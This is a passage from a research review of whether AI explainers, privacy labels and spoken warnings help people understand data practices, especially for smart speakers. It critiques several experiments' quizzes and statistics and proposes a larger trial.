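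Nissenbaum could answer that opinion polls don't settle what the norms are, and that a practice can be wrong even if a fifth of people would accept it. But someone has to say what the norm is, which is difficult for devices as new as smart speakers. For example, it is unclear whether asking one about a rash is more like talking to a doctor or looking something up in a library. Solove's version avoids some of this difficulty because people can still say yes to a range of uses. The case for outright prohibition seems strongest where nearly everyone would refuse and the harm would be serious.

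### Notices without consent

Susser (2019), in *Notice After Notice-and-Consent*, argues that notices are still useful even if rules or software take over the decision. Susser accepts that people cannot give meaningful consent to most data practices, but thinks this counts against consent, not notice. Knowing what happens to their data gives people more control over how they act, even when nobody asks their permission. Someone who knows that a speaker sends audio after accidental activations can take a private phone call in another room, mute the device, warn a guest or complain to a regulator.

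The facial recognition study offers some support. Participants found ordinary security surveillance the least surprising use and the most acceptable. Even so, 60% wanted to be told about it at least the first time they encountered it in a place. Some of them may have wanted to know about cameras they would have accepted anyway. If Susser is right, an AI explainer could be worth having in a country with strict data laws, or alongside a privacy assistant. Researchers would then need to measure what people do with their knowledge, such as moving or muting the speaker, as well as whether they accept the terms.

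### What evidence about understanding could change

Supporters of privacy assistants object to the number of decisions people face, so they have little reason to care if an AI explainer raises quiz scores by ten points. They should care more if understanding changes what people ask for. Researchers could test this by asking people an assistant's setup questions, explaining the data practices, and then asking the questions again. If many people's new answers put them in a different group, the assistant would have been predicting uninformed preferences and would need an explainer at setup. The explanation would be unnecessary for this purpose if almost everyone stayed in the same group.

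Better quiz scores would not persuade Solove either. On the blog of his training company, TeachPrivacy, he writes that after 25 years of studying privacy he still cannot make thoughtful choices about his own data. To do so, he would need to question each company's engineers and read its risk assessments and data-transfer agreements, then repeat this for thousands of other companies. An explainer that works from the published policy has none of this information. Solove would need evidence that people can foresee what will happen to their data, which is much harder to produce than better quiz scores. Even if people could foresee this, Nissenbaum would not consider an inappropriate flow of information acceptable.

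Both approaches can use studies of what people believe before they see any notice. In the German fitness-app experiment, people without a notice tended to assume that the app treated their data well. Someone designing a better notice would see that assumption as a mistake to correct, but under a law that protects reasonable expectations, it would be evidence of how the company ought to behave.

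## Whether AI explainers raise tested understanding

The people who build AI explainers predict that a conversation will teach people more about a company's data practices than a document. The best direct evidence comes from two experiments in which people either talked to software or read a document, then took a quiz. Those who talked to it scored 27 percentage points higher in one experiment and 15 points higher in the other. Neither experiment involved a home device or compared the software with a privacy label.

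### An explainer for privacy policies

Sun, Zhou and Jiang (2025), in *Empowering Users in Digital Privacy Management Through Interactive LLM-Based Agents*, reported the larger gain. Their explainer runs on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken. The user gives it the web address of a privacy policy. It splits the policy into sections, sorts them into ten categories such as third-party sharing and data retention, summarises them, and looks for opt-out links. It then takes the user through the main points and answers questions, so users don't have to know what to ask. This matters because novices who tried PRISMe relied mostly on its suggested questions.

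The researchers randomly assigned 100 people, aged 18 to 65, to two groups of 50. One group read a privacy policy and the other used the explainer. Everyone then answered three multiple-choice questions about what types of data the company collected, whether it shared the data with third parties, and what rights users had. The explainer group averaged 2.6 correct answers out of 3 (87%), and the policy group averaged 1.8 (60%). The published figures give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5 to 1.1 questions for the difference, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

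The explainer's users also finished faster, taking 5.5 minutes on average, while the policy's readers took 15.8. Sun and colleagues write that they recorded these times, but their questionnaire asks participants to enter the minutes themselves. If the times are roughly right, the policy's readers had long enough to read almost 4,000 words at 250 words a minute, and they were far more diligent than people are at home. The parents whom Ma and colleagues gave a plain-text policy spent a median of ten seconds on it. The explainer therefore did better than careful reading, which is harder to beat than the usual skim.

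### Problems with the quiz

Two of the three questions had "all of the above" as an option. The first listed contact information, location and browsing history. The third listed the rights to access and modify data, request its deletion and opt out of its use. Sun and colleagues do not give the correct answers, but "all of the above" is probably right for both, since large companies' policies usually mention every item. Someone who recognised two items could choose "all of the above" without knowing the rest.

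If "all of the above" is the correct answer to two of the three questions, people who had read nothing but chose it both times and guessed at the remaining question would average 2.25 out of 3 (1 + 1 + 0.25). That is higher than the average for people who said they had spent 15 minutes with the policy. A summary that lists several kinds of data makes "all of the above" look right, whereas someone who has read a long policy may remember one item vividly and choose that. Part of the gain in scores could therefore come from a general impression that the company does a lot of things.

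The question about third parties has a different weakness, because two of its options, "yes" and "only with user consent", can both be true of the same company. For instance, a company might share data with suppliers without asking users but ask before sharing it with advertisers. An explainer that only tells people the company shares data would make the choice easier without making it more accurate.

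None of the questions required interpretation or covered details such as how long the company keeps data. The quiz was also too easy to show how much the explainer's users had learned. They averaged 2.6 out of 3, so more than half must have got everything right.

Sun and colleagues recruited participants through social platforms and personal networks. Random assignment makes it unlikely that one group knew more to begin with. But friends and acquaintances may have guessed that the researchers hoped the explainer would do well, which could have influenced their effort and especially their ratings. The researchers also don't name the policy that participants read, or say whether people could still consult the policy or the explainer during the quiz. If the explainer was still available, the scores partly reflect its help rather than what participants understood.

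Both groups had to view the material they were given, and the group without the explainer got the raw policy. A good privacy label or a printed copy of the explainer's summary might have produced much of the same gain, particularly on questions as general as these.

### Recomputing the effect sizes

Sun and colleagues report their results as effect sizes as well as averages. The measure they use, Cohen's d, divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of individual scores. With groups of equal size,

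d = (M₁ − M₂) ÷ √((s₁² + s₂²)/2),

where M is a group's average and s its standard deviation. For the quiz this is (2.6 − 1.8) ÷ √((0.6² + 0.7²)/2) = 0.8 ÷ 0.65 = 1.23, which matches the reported 1.24 apart from rounding. Several other measures do not match:

| Measure | Policy, average | Explainer, average | Reported d | Recomputed d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz score (out of 3) | 1.8 | 2.6 | 1.24 | 1.23 |
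| Three ratings of ease and clarity (1 to 5) | 2.5 to 2.9 | 4.1 to 4.3 | 1.69 to 2.13 | 1.6 to 2.1 |
| Time (minutes) | 15.8 | 5.5 | 2.32 | 4.7 |
| Mental demand, difficulty and frustration (0 to 10) | 7.2 to 7.8 | 3.0 to 3.5 | 2.23 to 2.81 | 3.4 to 4.4 |
| Trust and confidence (1 to 5) | 2.6 to 2.8 | 4.4 to 4.5 | 1.57 to 1.62 | 2.5 to 2.8 |

The time result shows the problem most clearly. The published standard deviations are 2.5 and 1.8 minutes, so the ten-minute difference is 4.7 standard deviations. The reported effect size is 2.32, which would require a typical standard deviation of about 4.4 minutes, twice what the table gives. The reported t-statistic of 11.62 matches that effect size, but the published means and standard deviations imply about 24. Some of the published numbers must be wrong, and outsiders can't tell which without the raw data.

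The reported effects are smaller than the recomputed ones, so the mistakes don't exaggerate the explainer's benefit. But the recomputed effects are implausibly large for opinions. A difference of four standard deviations in rated difficulty would mean that almost everyone with the explainer found the task easier than even the most comfortable readers of the policy did.

Sun and colleagues also state that their data passed a standard test for a normal, bell-shaped distribution. The quiz scores should have failed it, because they could take only four values and more than half of the explainer group had the highest one. A t-test on groups of 50 is usually reliable even when scores are not normally distributed, and the quiz difference would very probably remain under a better analysis. It is still reasonable to believe that the explainer helped, but to put little weight on the figure of 27 points.

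### A chatbot that slowed people down

Researchers who run studies online have much the same problem as speaker companies, because participants click through consent forms without reading them. An earlier experiment, *Inform the uninformed* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2023), tested a chatbot as a remedy. The researchers recruited Americans for what looked like a survey about problematic social media use. Half got the consent form on a page, divided into clear sections. The other half got the same text from a chatbot called Rumi, which presented one section at a time, took typed questions, and asked twice whether the person had any.

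Participants then completed the survey before taking an unannounced quiz about the form. Some questions were about what they would do in a given situation, such as how they would protect their privacy after a data breach. The final analysis covered 238 people, 119 in each group. Those who had talked to Rumi scored an average of 61%, compared with 46% for those who had seen the form. After adjusting for age, education and other characteristics, Xiao and colleagues estimated an effect of 0.55 standard deviations, with a 94% interval of 0.28 to 0.80. Without adjustment, the effect is about 0.67 standard deviations.

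The researchers also planted two odd phrases in the form, one about an orange cat and one about a blue background, and later asked people to pick out the colours. Rumi's group did somewhat better, averaging 0.76 out of 2 compared with 0.51. Only 26 of the 238 participants got both colours right, so most people missed at least one even with the chatbot.

This is a more realistic test than the one by Sun and colleagues. People could not avoid the chatbot, but they thought the survey was the point of the study and could click "Next" as fast as they liked. The quiz came after another task, and its questions required more than recognising a list.

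The two experiments also produced their gains in opposite ways. Rumi slowed down people who would otherwise have skimmed. People spent an average of 7.75 minutes on consent with Rumi, compared with 1.24 minutes with the form. Sun and colleagues' explainer saved time for people who would otherwise have spent a quarter of an hour reading the privacy policy. Rumi used the same wording as the form, so clearer writing can't explain its gain, except in the answers it gave to questions. Sun and colleagues' explainer replaced the legal wording altogether.

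Much of Rumi's effect may come from extra attention. In a study by Ma and colleagues, parents scored an average of 63% when a policy was split into six pages, with important terms highlighted and a five-second wait on each page, compared with 52% for parents who saw plain text. Neither format involved conversation, and the differences among the study's six designs were not statistically significant. In *Designing for Understanding*, an eye-tracking experiment with 48 people, Xiao, Wu and Jo (2026) found that a policy's layout had no overall effect on comprehension, but people who looked at the text longer tended to answer more questions correctly.

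Rumi's users did take part in the conversation. They asked 449 questions, nearly four each, and Rumi answered 389 of them. More than half concerned the study, including its risks and what would happen to people's information, and about a fifth were small talk. Xiao and colleagues set out to test the chatbot as a whole, so we can't tell from their results how much the answers contributed. They could have measured this by adding a third group that received the text from Rumi but couldn't ask questions.

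Rumi also had an advantage over today's explainers, because people had checked its answers beforehand. The team collected likely questions from 54 pilot participants and wrote answers, creating a database of more than 200 question-and-answer pairs. They used GPT-3, an early language model, only to produce alternative wordings, and checked them all by hand. A speaker company could prepare answers this way for its own product, but a third party explaining every device on the market would have to let a language model compose them.

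### What has followed

Since then, developers have built many more explainers, but few have tested what users understand. The most similar later work to Rumi is in medicine, where Dababneh and colleagues counted only three randomised trials of AI-assisted consent.

In *Smart Privacy Policy Assistant*, Kalvakuntla, Tang and colleagues (2026) claim that their software improves comprehension of privacy policies, but they give almost no detail about the gain. The software breaks a policy into clauses, gives it a risk score from 0 to 100, and warns people when they are about to give information to a high-risk service. The researchers write in a short appendix that participants who used it showed "significantly higher comprehension", identified risky services more accurately, and were less likely to accept practices that conflicted with preferences they had stated beforehand.

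Kalvakuntla and colleagues do not report the number of participants, the recruitment method, the questions, the scores or the statistical test. The only figure in the appendix concerns the distribution of risk scores. Comparing people's decisions with their earlier preferences is a good idea because it measures more than a quiz does, but without numbers the result can't count as evidence of a gain. The paper gives much more detail about how accurately the software classifies clauses.

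Freiberger, Dresch and colleagues (CHI 2026), in *Who Explains Privacy Policies to Me?*, put an AI explainer into a virtual-reality app store, as either a text chat or a talking avatar. The 21 participants chose among productivity apps, first without help and then with each version of the explainer, and asked an average of nine follow-up questions. Several said the explainer made them more aware of what apps collected, and some ruled out apps with poor privacy ratings. Price, usefulness and appearance still mattered more to their choices.

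The researchers used interviews rather than a quiz to study how the two versions affected comprehension. Everyone shopped without help first, so people may have become more careful partly because the study kept drawing their attention to privacy. The PRISMe study by Freiberger and colleagues also had no quiz.

No published trial appears to have tested whether an AI explainer improves comprehension of smart-home privacy notices. The closest recent work, *Evaluating Smart Home Device User Responses to their (Un)Confirmed Privacy Expectations* (2026), studied how people react when their own devices at home do or don't behave as they expected. The participants were volunteers who used IoT Inspector, a program that shows people what their home devices send over the internet, so they may have been unusually interested in data practices. Such participants would be a problem for a trial of explainers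 too, because they are the most likely to ask questions.

### Comparing explainers with labels

Comparing these gains with those from privacy labels does not establish that explainers are several times better. The comparison should also include a large trial of AI-written text, because it tested clearer wording without a conversation. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025) used Google's Gemini model to simplify 31 short texts on subjects including law, finance and medicine. They gave 4,563 people the original versions, the simplified versions or both, then asked two multiple-choice questions about each text, with five options per question.

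Simplification raised the overall score from 44.3% to 48.2%. The gain was largest for biomedical articles, at 14.6 points, and was only 3.5 points for legal texts. People scored up to nine points lower when they could not look back at the text, but simplification helped about as much as when they could.

| Study | Comparison | Test conditions | Gain, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | AI explainer instead of policy | Forced exposure, three questions | 27 |
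| Xiao and colleagues | Chatbot instead of form with the same text | Unannounced quiz after a survey | 15 |
| Guidroz and colleagues | AI-simplified legal text instead of original | Forced exposure, two questions per text | 3.5 |
| Méndez and Such | Privacy label instead of policy | Forced exposure, open-book, eight true/false items | 4.5 predicted, 1 in raw scores |

The 22-point difference between the explainer's 27-point gain and the label's 4.5-point gain is meaningless, because a percentage point does not represent a fixed amount of understanding. In the experiment by Méndez and Such, people given plain text scored 27 points higher on identically worded statements when the policy was TikTok's than when it was OpenAI's, a difference as large as the explainer's gain.

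The choice of questions can matter just as much. Parents in the study by Ma and colleagues got the hardest of the six questions right 32% of the time and the easiest 78%. A quiz with only the three hardest or three easiest questions would have produced a very different average, and scores have less room to improve on questions that most people already get right.

The comparison groups also read under different conditions. The people who read the policy in Sun and colleagues' experiment said they took nearly 16 minutes, while those with Rumi's consent form took just over one. Méndez and Such made everyone spend at least 90 seconds and let them look up the answers. It is easier to achieve a gain over people who barely read than over people who can search the text.

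Converting each gain to standard deviations removes the difference in scales but leaves these other differences. It can also add a new one, because the spread of scores depends on how long the quiz is and how varied the participants are. Dababneh and colleagues faced the same difficulty when they reviewed studies of AI in medical consent. They found only one outcome, the reading level of the text, that enough studies had measured in a comparable way. Even for that outcome, they attributed 98% of the variation in results to real differences between the studies, and decided not to combine the results.

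In these results, rewriting a short legal passage helped a little, while tools that guided people through a whole document helped more. One reason may be that an explainer also finds the relevant passage, which is much of the work in reading a long policy. In a pilot, Guidroz and colleagues found that long texts turned their comprehension test into a search task, so they shortened the texts. To learn whether an explainer works better than a label, researchers have to give both to similar people and ask them the same questions.

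### The missing trial

Although an experiment with 240 people has compared privacy labels with chatbots, no published trial appears to have compared policy, label and explainer under natural exposure with a delayed test. A trial of this kind could invite people to set up a new smart speaker, use it for a week and give their opinion of it. Nobody would mention privacy until the end. The researchers would randomly assign each household to one of four versions of the setup app:

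- Policy: the full privacy policy behind the usual link.
- Label: the same link, plus a privacy label on a screen of its own.
- Explainer: the same link, plus an offer to ask an AI explainer about the speaker's data practices.
- Label and explainer: the link, the label and the offer together.

Comparing the explainer with the label would test the builders' claim. For a company that already has a good label, the useful comparison is between the label alone and the label with the explainer, because it shows what the conversation adds. Because so few people open policy links, the policy group would also show roughly what people believe without any notice.

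A week later, everyone would take the same quiz without access to the notices or the explainer, because a test right after setup would measure only what people could remember for a few minutes. In *Explanation Navigator* (2026), an experiment on chatbots that help people interpret an AI system's scores for applicants, researchers also removed the chatbot before the main test, and they asked about applicants whom participants had not seen before. The speaker quiz could also describe a new household and ask what data the company would still hold if someone there had asked the speaker about a rash on Monday.

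The question writers should work from the policy without seeing the label or the explainer's answers, so that the questions don't favour either. Guidroz and colleagues took this precaution with their simplified texts. The quiz should include factual and interpretive questions and offer "don't know" as an answer, but not "all of the above".

The analysis would have to count everyone in their original group, whether or not they opened anything. Comparing only the people who used the explainer with everyone who saw the label would mix the explainer's effect with the effect of being curious enough to use it. Removing inattentive participants, as studies usually do, would cause a similar problem. Méndez and Such excluded nearly a quarter of their participants for inattention. That is reasonable when testing how well a format works for people who try to understand it, but a trial under natural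 exposure should include inattentive people too.

Dropouts are harder to deal with. In the study by Ma and colleagues, 914 of the 1,207 people who began did not finish, and most of them left near the start. If an explainer interrupted setup and caused more people to give up, those who stayed would be unusually patient, and the explainer would look better than it was. The researchers should report dropouts for each group and invite people who gave up on setup to take the quiz anyway.

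### How many people it would need

The number of participants depends on the smallest effect worth finding. In units of standard deviations, the difference between two groups of n people has a standard error of about √(2/n). To have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of size d at the usual 5% significance level, d must be about 2.8 times the standard error (1.96 for the significance level plus 0.84 for the 80% chance). Solving for n gives

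n = 2 × 2.8² ÷ d² ≈ 16 ÷ d² per group.

To detect an effect of 0.2, the trial needs 16 ÷ 0.04 = 400 people in each group, or 1,600 in all. If individual scores vary by about 22 points, as they did in the experiment with Rumi, an effect of 0.2 is 4 or 5 percentage points, about the gain Méndez and Such predicted for their label. If a quarter of participants dropped out before the quiz, the researchers would have to recruit more than 2,100 people. The German fitness-app experiment had 2,274, so a trial of this size is feasible online with a simulated device, though expensive with real speakers.

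A trial with 50 people per group, like the one by Sun and colleagues, can reliably detect only effects of at least √(16/50), or about 0.57 standard deviations. That was enough for the very large difference they found. It would not be enough to compare an explainer with a good label, where the difference is likely to be smaller, and a statistically non-significant result would be little evidence that the two work equally well. Ma and colleagues faced the same limit with 46 to 55 parents per group, which may explain why an 11-point difference between two of their designs was inconclusive.

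A study needs even more participants when people can choose whether to open the explainer, because those who never open it learn nothing from it. If 16% of people open it and gain 1.23 standard deviations, the average gain across the whole group is only about 0.2 standard deviations. The table applies this calculation to three opening rates from earlier experiments with written policies. The results are rough, since people who choose to open an explainer may gain more or less than those told to use it, but they are good enough for planning.

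| Share who open the explainer | People needed per group if users gain 1.23, as in Sun and colleagues | People needed per group if users gain 0.55, as in Xiao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (link in the fitness app) | About 17,000 | About 85,000 |
| 16% (ordinary button in the British trial) | About 410 | About 2,100 |
| 33% (button with "5 min read") | About 100 | About 490 |

It would make sense to run a smaller trial with forced exposure first. The medical research on conversation suggests a gain of about ten points, or roughly 0.45 standard deviations, which takes about 80 people per group to detect. If the explainer couldn't beat the label even when everyone used it, there would be little reason to pay for the larger trial. If it did, the researchers could run a pilot to measure how many people open it at home, then set the larger trial's sample size. They could also test a version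 that starts the conversation during setup, which would reach nearly everyone and so need far fewer participants than one behind a link.

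## Whether people at home will ask, and can follow a spoken answer

In the experiments on AI explainers, researchers presented the software to people, and most of them then used it. No researcher does this at home, so a smart speaker's explainer can inform people there only if somebody asks it a question or it starts talking unprompted. The listener must then follow an answer that they hear once and cannot see.

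Whether owners will ask about privacy and whether they can follow a spoken answer are separate questions, and evidence on one does little to settle the other. Owners might never ask but understand well when told, or they might ask often and forget the answer almost immediately.

### How often owners look for privacy information

The smart-speaker users Lau and colleagues interviewed in 2018 rarely used the privacy controls, and newer interviews suggest little has changed. For *Enhancing Transparency in AI Voice Assistants*, a student project at Carnegie Mellon University, Liu, Sahu and Chandrahasan (2025) interviewed 11 people who had each used a voice assistant at least ten times in the previous three months. Two had read a voice assistant's privacy policy. Three had limited data collection during setup, and one regularly deleted her recordings.

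An explainer would remove only some of their reasons for not bothering. It could help those who found policies too long or full of jargon. It would be less help to those who said they would accept the terms anyway, or to the participant who thought the company already knew so much that deleting anything was pointless. Another participant said that managing privacy, even when it takes seconds, was "extra effort that nobody's really willing to do" because she saw no immediate benefit.

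A larger survey, reported in *SKILLPOV* (Yan, Liao and colleagues, 2025), found a higher figure. Of 52 voice-assistant users, 20 (38%) said they had read the privacy policy of at least one Alexa skill, an app that an outside developer makes for Amazon's speakers. The true share among owners is probably lower, because the survey relied on self-reports and the researchers had already excluded 50 respondents who failed checks for careful reading.

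People also have to know that there is something to ask. Major and colleagues surveyed 237 Alexa users and found that 62.4% wrongly believed Amazon had programmed everything Alexa says (cited in Liu and colleagues). More experienced users were more likely to mistake an outside developer's app for one of Amazon's own features. Someone who makes either mistake has no reason to ask which other company receives their answers.

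People ask questions once a conversation has begun, as users of the chatbot Rumi and the virtual-reality app store did. But Rumi invited questions and the app store suggested them. Liu and colleagues' interviewees also tried a spoken assistant, while a screen listed topics to ask about. One said she might not have thought of the questions on her own. Another wanted to look through the settings in the app first, because "we might not always know what to ask for".

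A badly chosen question can also get a true answer that leaves out important facts. An owner who asks "Are you always recording?" may learn about the wake word and be reassured, without hearing about the transcripts that Amazon keeps. Researchers who grade an explainer on questions they wrote themselves will miss this problem. A better test would let people ask whatever occurs to them, then quiz them on the important facts, whether or not they asked about them.

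### Notices that interrupt a chatbot

An assistant could speak first instead of waiting for questions. Researchers have tried this mainly with on-screen chatbots, where software can check a message before the person sends it.

In *CLEAR*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) built a browser tool that detects personal details as someone types. Suppose a person asks ChatGPT to write to a client and includes an email address and a phone number. A pop-up lists the two types of data. If the person clicks "Know more", it expands to show who may receive the data and why, based on the company's privacy policy. It also shows possible risks, written by a language model that receives the types of data but not the address or number.

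Thirteen people tried the tool with ChatGPT and 15 with the AI assistant in Gmail. Chen and colleagues report that it improved participants' understanding of data practices, and that most would delete the personal details or replace them with invented ones. But before seeing the tool, everyone had done the task without it, heard what the study was about, and answered questions about who could see their data. They then had five minutes to explore the tool before using it. Because of this preparation, the results are only weak evidence that people would click "Know more" in everyday use, though they are good evidence that people can use such a pop-up.

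Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, hid their interest in privacy from ten computer science students, who used a copy of ChatGPT to summarise emails, search contracts and draft messages. The documents contained names, addresses, dates of birth and social security numbers. In the first session, eight of the ten showed no sign of thinking about privacy and shared most of these details. One removed a few but later stopped doing so, and one hardly used the chatbot. Yet in an earlier survey all ten had said that people could protect sensitive information by leaving it out.

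In the second session, a panel opened beside the conversation whenever a student tried to send a message containing such details. The panel listed the details, let the student remove or disguise each one, and gave shortcuts to two of the chatbot's privacy settings. Students could ignore it and send the message anyway. One student hardly used the chatbot. Of the other nine, eight disguised at least some of the details, including three who disguised all of them.

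In the experiment's first session, both privacy settings were behind a profile icon, as in the real ChatGPT, and nobody looked for them. In the second session, which had shortcuts to the settings, eight students explored them and five used at least one. Speaker owners who never open the privacy menu may therefore care more about privacy than they seem to. Wording also mattered for one student, who said she would opt out of sharing her conversations for training but left the setting on after reading a description modelled on ChatGPT's own.

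The panel also narrowed the students' attention. By design, it left out some sensitive details, such as bank account numbers. Four students noticed such details or suspected that the panel had missed some, but did nothing about them. Only one other student looked for them. People may similarly assume that an assistant's warnings cover everything that matters.

Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo also asked the students about privacy at least a week before and after the sessions (*Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents*, 2026). Afterward, all ten could describe a way to disguise individual details, compared with three before. They learned this from what they did in the sessions. Their views on what counts as sensitive and why it matters barely changed. The panel had included five questions and answers on those subjects, but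 only two students opened them and only one read any part.

The numbers are only a rough guide, because there were just ten students and the panel always came in the second session. Still, an explainer that offers to answer privacy questions is more like the neglected questions and answers than the buttons.

### Spoken warnings before a request for data

*Privacy by Voice* (Sabir et al., 2026) studied how people would like a smart speaker to interrupt them. An Alexa skill can get personal information from the customer's Amazon account, which requires the customer's permission, or by asking for it aloud, which does not.

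The researchers first interviewed 21 Alexa users in the United States, most of them young and well educated. About half did not realise that skills came from outside companies that could receive their information. "I didn't know 'brown noise' was not part of Alexa," one said. Another disliked that developers could "bypass that privacy settings menu by just asking you directly". Most wanted a warning before they gave out information. Some wanted the warning to name the company that would receive it, and some wanted a chance to refuse.

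Sabir and colleagues then designed warnings that varied in five ways:

- Relevance: the app needed the information, or it did not.
- Permission: the warning waited for the person to agree, or the app carried on.
- Timing: the warning came before the request, or after the person had answered.
- Phone: a notification appeared on the person's phone as well, or the warning was only spoken.
- Voice: the warning used Alexa's usual voice, or a different one.

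This gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The study dropped eight in which the warning asked for permission after the person had already answered, and four that would have required people to give permission on a screen, leaving 20.

In the study, 160 Americans who owned a home assistant watched videos of these warnings. In each video, an Echo speaker ran a to-do list app. For half of the participants, the app asked for a phone number so it could text them reminders, and for the other half it asked for a home address, which it did not need, to "complete the profile". The warning began with a tone, lasted about ten seconds, and explained that personal information would go to the app's outside developers. Each person watched the app without a warning and then with five of the ten versions of the warning, and rated from 1 to 5 how much they would like Alexa to adopt each one.

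The table gives the average ratings for the warnings that did not use a phone.

| Spoken warning | Phone number, usual voice | Phone number, different voice | Home address, usual voice | Home address, different voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the request, waits for permission | 3.93 | 3.33 | 3.93 | 3.30 |
| Before the request, does not wait | 4.03 | 2.62 | 3.55 | 3.25 |
| After the person has answered | 3.18 | 2.51 | 2.93 | 2.60 |

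Participants preferred a warning in the usual voice, before the request. For the phone number, voice mattered more than timing. A different voice reduced the odds of a higher rating by 66%, and a late warning by 49%. For the home address, timing mattered more, with a late warning reducing the odds by 70% and a different voice by 45%. This makes sense, because a late warning is more annoying when there was no good reason to give the information. Sabir and colleagues single out the voice as the most important factor, but this was true only for the phone number.

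Adding a phone notification made no clear difference, and neither did waiting for permission. The design could not isolate the effect of waiting, however, because every warning that waited also came before the request and without a phone notification. Participants did not seem to mind the interruption. They rated the warnings that used Alexa's usual voice and waited for permission as the least inconvenient. But they were watching a video, not using Alexa themselves while busy at home.

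The study measured which version people liked, which may not be the one that informs them best. Several interviewees had suggested a different voice because it would signal that another company was involved, which many Alexa users don't realize. A warning in Alexa's voice sounds more pleasant, but it could leave people thinking that Amazon is asking. The researchers could have tested this by asking viewers who would receive the phone number. The warning also left out what information the app wanted and why, so even someone who understood every word would have learned little about the app's data practices.

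Yan and colleagues propose a fuller notice at the start of each skill, which they call Privacy Notice over Voice. A program reads the skill's code to identify what data the skill collects, and a language model writes a short notice. In their example, the speaker announces that the skill will collect the user's name and phone number and ask for permission to use their email address. The user can then continue or leave.

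Of the 52 people in their survey, 92.3% liked the design, and 67.3% thought the start of a skill was the best place for the notice. The researchers also played people a 253-word extract from a privacy policy, which would take about 100 seconds at a normal speaking pace, and a 20-word notice, which would take eight. Only 67.3% found the short notice more readable, perhaps because some people thought the longer text told them more.

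These figures are weak evidence about listening because the researchers played the recordings and then showed participants the same words on a screen. They also did not test what participants understood from the notice. They worded their question in a way that invited agreement, asking whether a "shorter, more easily understandable, and accessible" presentation would help. Another 12 students who used working versions of the skills gave similar opinions.

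### When the same notice keeps coming back

Habituation means responding less to something that repeats without consequence. The first time people hear a warning, they have to work out what it is. By the twentieth time, if it has never mattered, they recognise the opening tone and say "yes" without listening. When the warning later contains something new, they pay it no more attention than they paid the others.

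Smart speakers are especially prone to this because people use them so often. A household that heard a ten-second warning 20 times a day would spend about 20 hours a year listening to warnings. One of Sabir and colleagues' interviewees predicted that users would treat frequent warnings like the terms of a new app, where "we just click next next next".

In the chatbot experiment, two of the ten students found the repeated interruptions tedious within a single session, especially when the panel flagged names, which they did not consider sensitive. Some students reopened the privacy settings each time the panel appeared to confirm that nothing had changed. Hadi Nezhad and colleagues suggest hiding the parts of a notice that stay the same, so that people see mainly what is new.

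People disagree about how often they want to be warned. Of the 160 people who watched the Alexa videos, 63 wanted a warning only the first time they used a skill, 60 wanted one whenever it requested personal information, and 31 wanted one occasionally. A warning on first use would limit habituation, but in a shared home only the people in the room at the time would hear it. A reasonable compromise might be to warn people when an app asks for a new type of information, and every time it asks for sensitive information. Some interviewees wanted it to be impossible to switch off warnings about sensitive information.

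None of these studies lasted long enough to measure habituation. Participants encountered each notice for the first time in a session of about an hour or less. The results are therefore closer to a notice's best possible effect than to its effect after six months of use at home.

### Hearing an answer and reading one

Suppose an owner asks how long a smart speaker keeps recordings. The speaker answers that it keeps them for 18 months, unless the owner has chosen 3 months or has chosen not to save them, in which case it keeps a transcript for 30 days. Someone who loses track while reading this answer can go back to "unless", but someone listening to it has to notice that they are lost and ask to hear it again.

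Listening is also slower than reading. At 150 words a minute, the typical 2,500-word privacy policy would take 17 minutes to hear, compared with ten to read. Readers rarely read every word, since they can jump to the heading they want, but listeners cannot tell which sentences matter until they hear them.

Many of the 21 people in the virtual-reality study by Freiberger and colleagues preferred the text chat to the speaking avatar for complicated questions, because they could reread the answers and take their time. Some found the avatar natural and engaging, while others disliked its fixed pace or wanted to read along. The avatar also cut people off when they paused mid-sentence. Some participants, though, felt overwhelmed by the amount of text in the chat.

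This comparison cannot isolate the effect of speech. The researchers limited the avatar's answers to 25 words, or about ten seconds, but did not limit the chat's, and only the chat kept a transcript. The avatar also had a face, and one participant "hated having someone stare" at them. People may have preferred the chat because its answers were longer, it kept a transcript or it had no face watching them. The study didn't quiz participants, so we also can't tell which version taught them more. A better experiment would give people the same answers in speech or text, each in a short and a long version, and test them the next day.

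Liu and colleagues built a spoken assistant that is closer to a smart speaker. They called it Nexa, ran it on the language model Claude Haiku 4.5, and gave it a privacy policy adapted from Amazon's documents for Alexa. Every session began with a spoken summary of six points, including who might review recordings and how to delete them. Participants then asked what data Nexa collected, opted out of targeted advertising and deleted their recordings. They also did all three tasks in a mock phone app. Half the participants used the app first, and the other half started with Nexa.

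Nine of the 11 were satisfied with the voice version, and seven thought it told them enough. But when the researchers asked how they would rather learn about data practices, five chose the app and four the voice. One feared there would be "too much information to process verbally". Another worried about mishearing something and being unable to retrieve it later. Five wanted to see on a screen that a change to their settings had taken effect, and some would check the app even after Nexa had confirmed it.

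These preferences come from a small group of mostly tech-savvy people, some of whom were recruited through the researchers' friends and colleagues. This study had no quiz either, and Nexa sometimes described settings that did not exist, so a satisfied participant could have left believing something false.

The better evidence that people can learn from a spoken explanation is still the trial in which cancer patients talked to a nurse by telephone. But the nurse was skilled, and the patients had a strong reason to pay attention.

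### Which findings carry over to a speaker

The findings on timing carry over well to speakers. In the German fitness-app experiment, people learned most when the notice had its own screen. The students in the chatbot experiment began protecting data when the panel appeared as they pressed send, and Alexa users wanted to hear a warning before they answered. A speaker could make a short announcement during setup, or just before an app asks for something personal. The second option is technically feasible. Sabir and colleagues cite software that detects nearly all such requests, with false alarms in about 2% of cases.

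But a speaker cannot fully copy the chatbot panel, which held back a typed message until the student had decided what to do with it. When someone asks a speaker about a rash, the audio has usually reached the company's servers before any software can recognise that the subject is sensitive. A warning would then come after the person has spoken, the timing listeners liked least. For questions people volunteer, a general explanation at setup may be the only notice that comes early enough.

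The findings on attention also apply here, and they are discouraging for an explainer that waits for questions, since people would probably ignore a spoken offer as readily as a link or a settings menu. One user of Nexa wanted it to ask her guiding questions during setup, so that at least people wouldn't have to think of their own.

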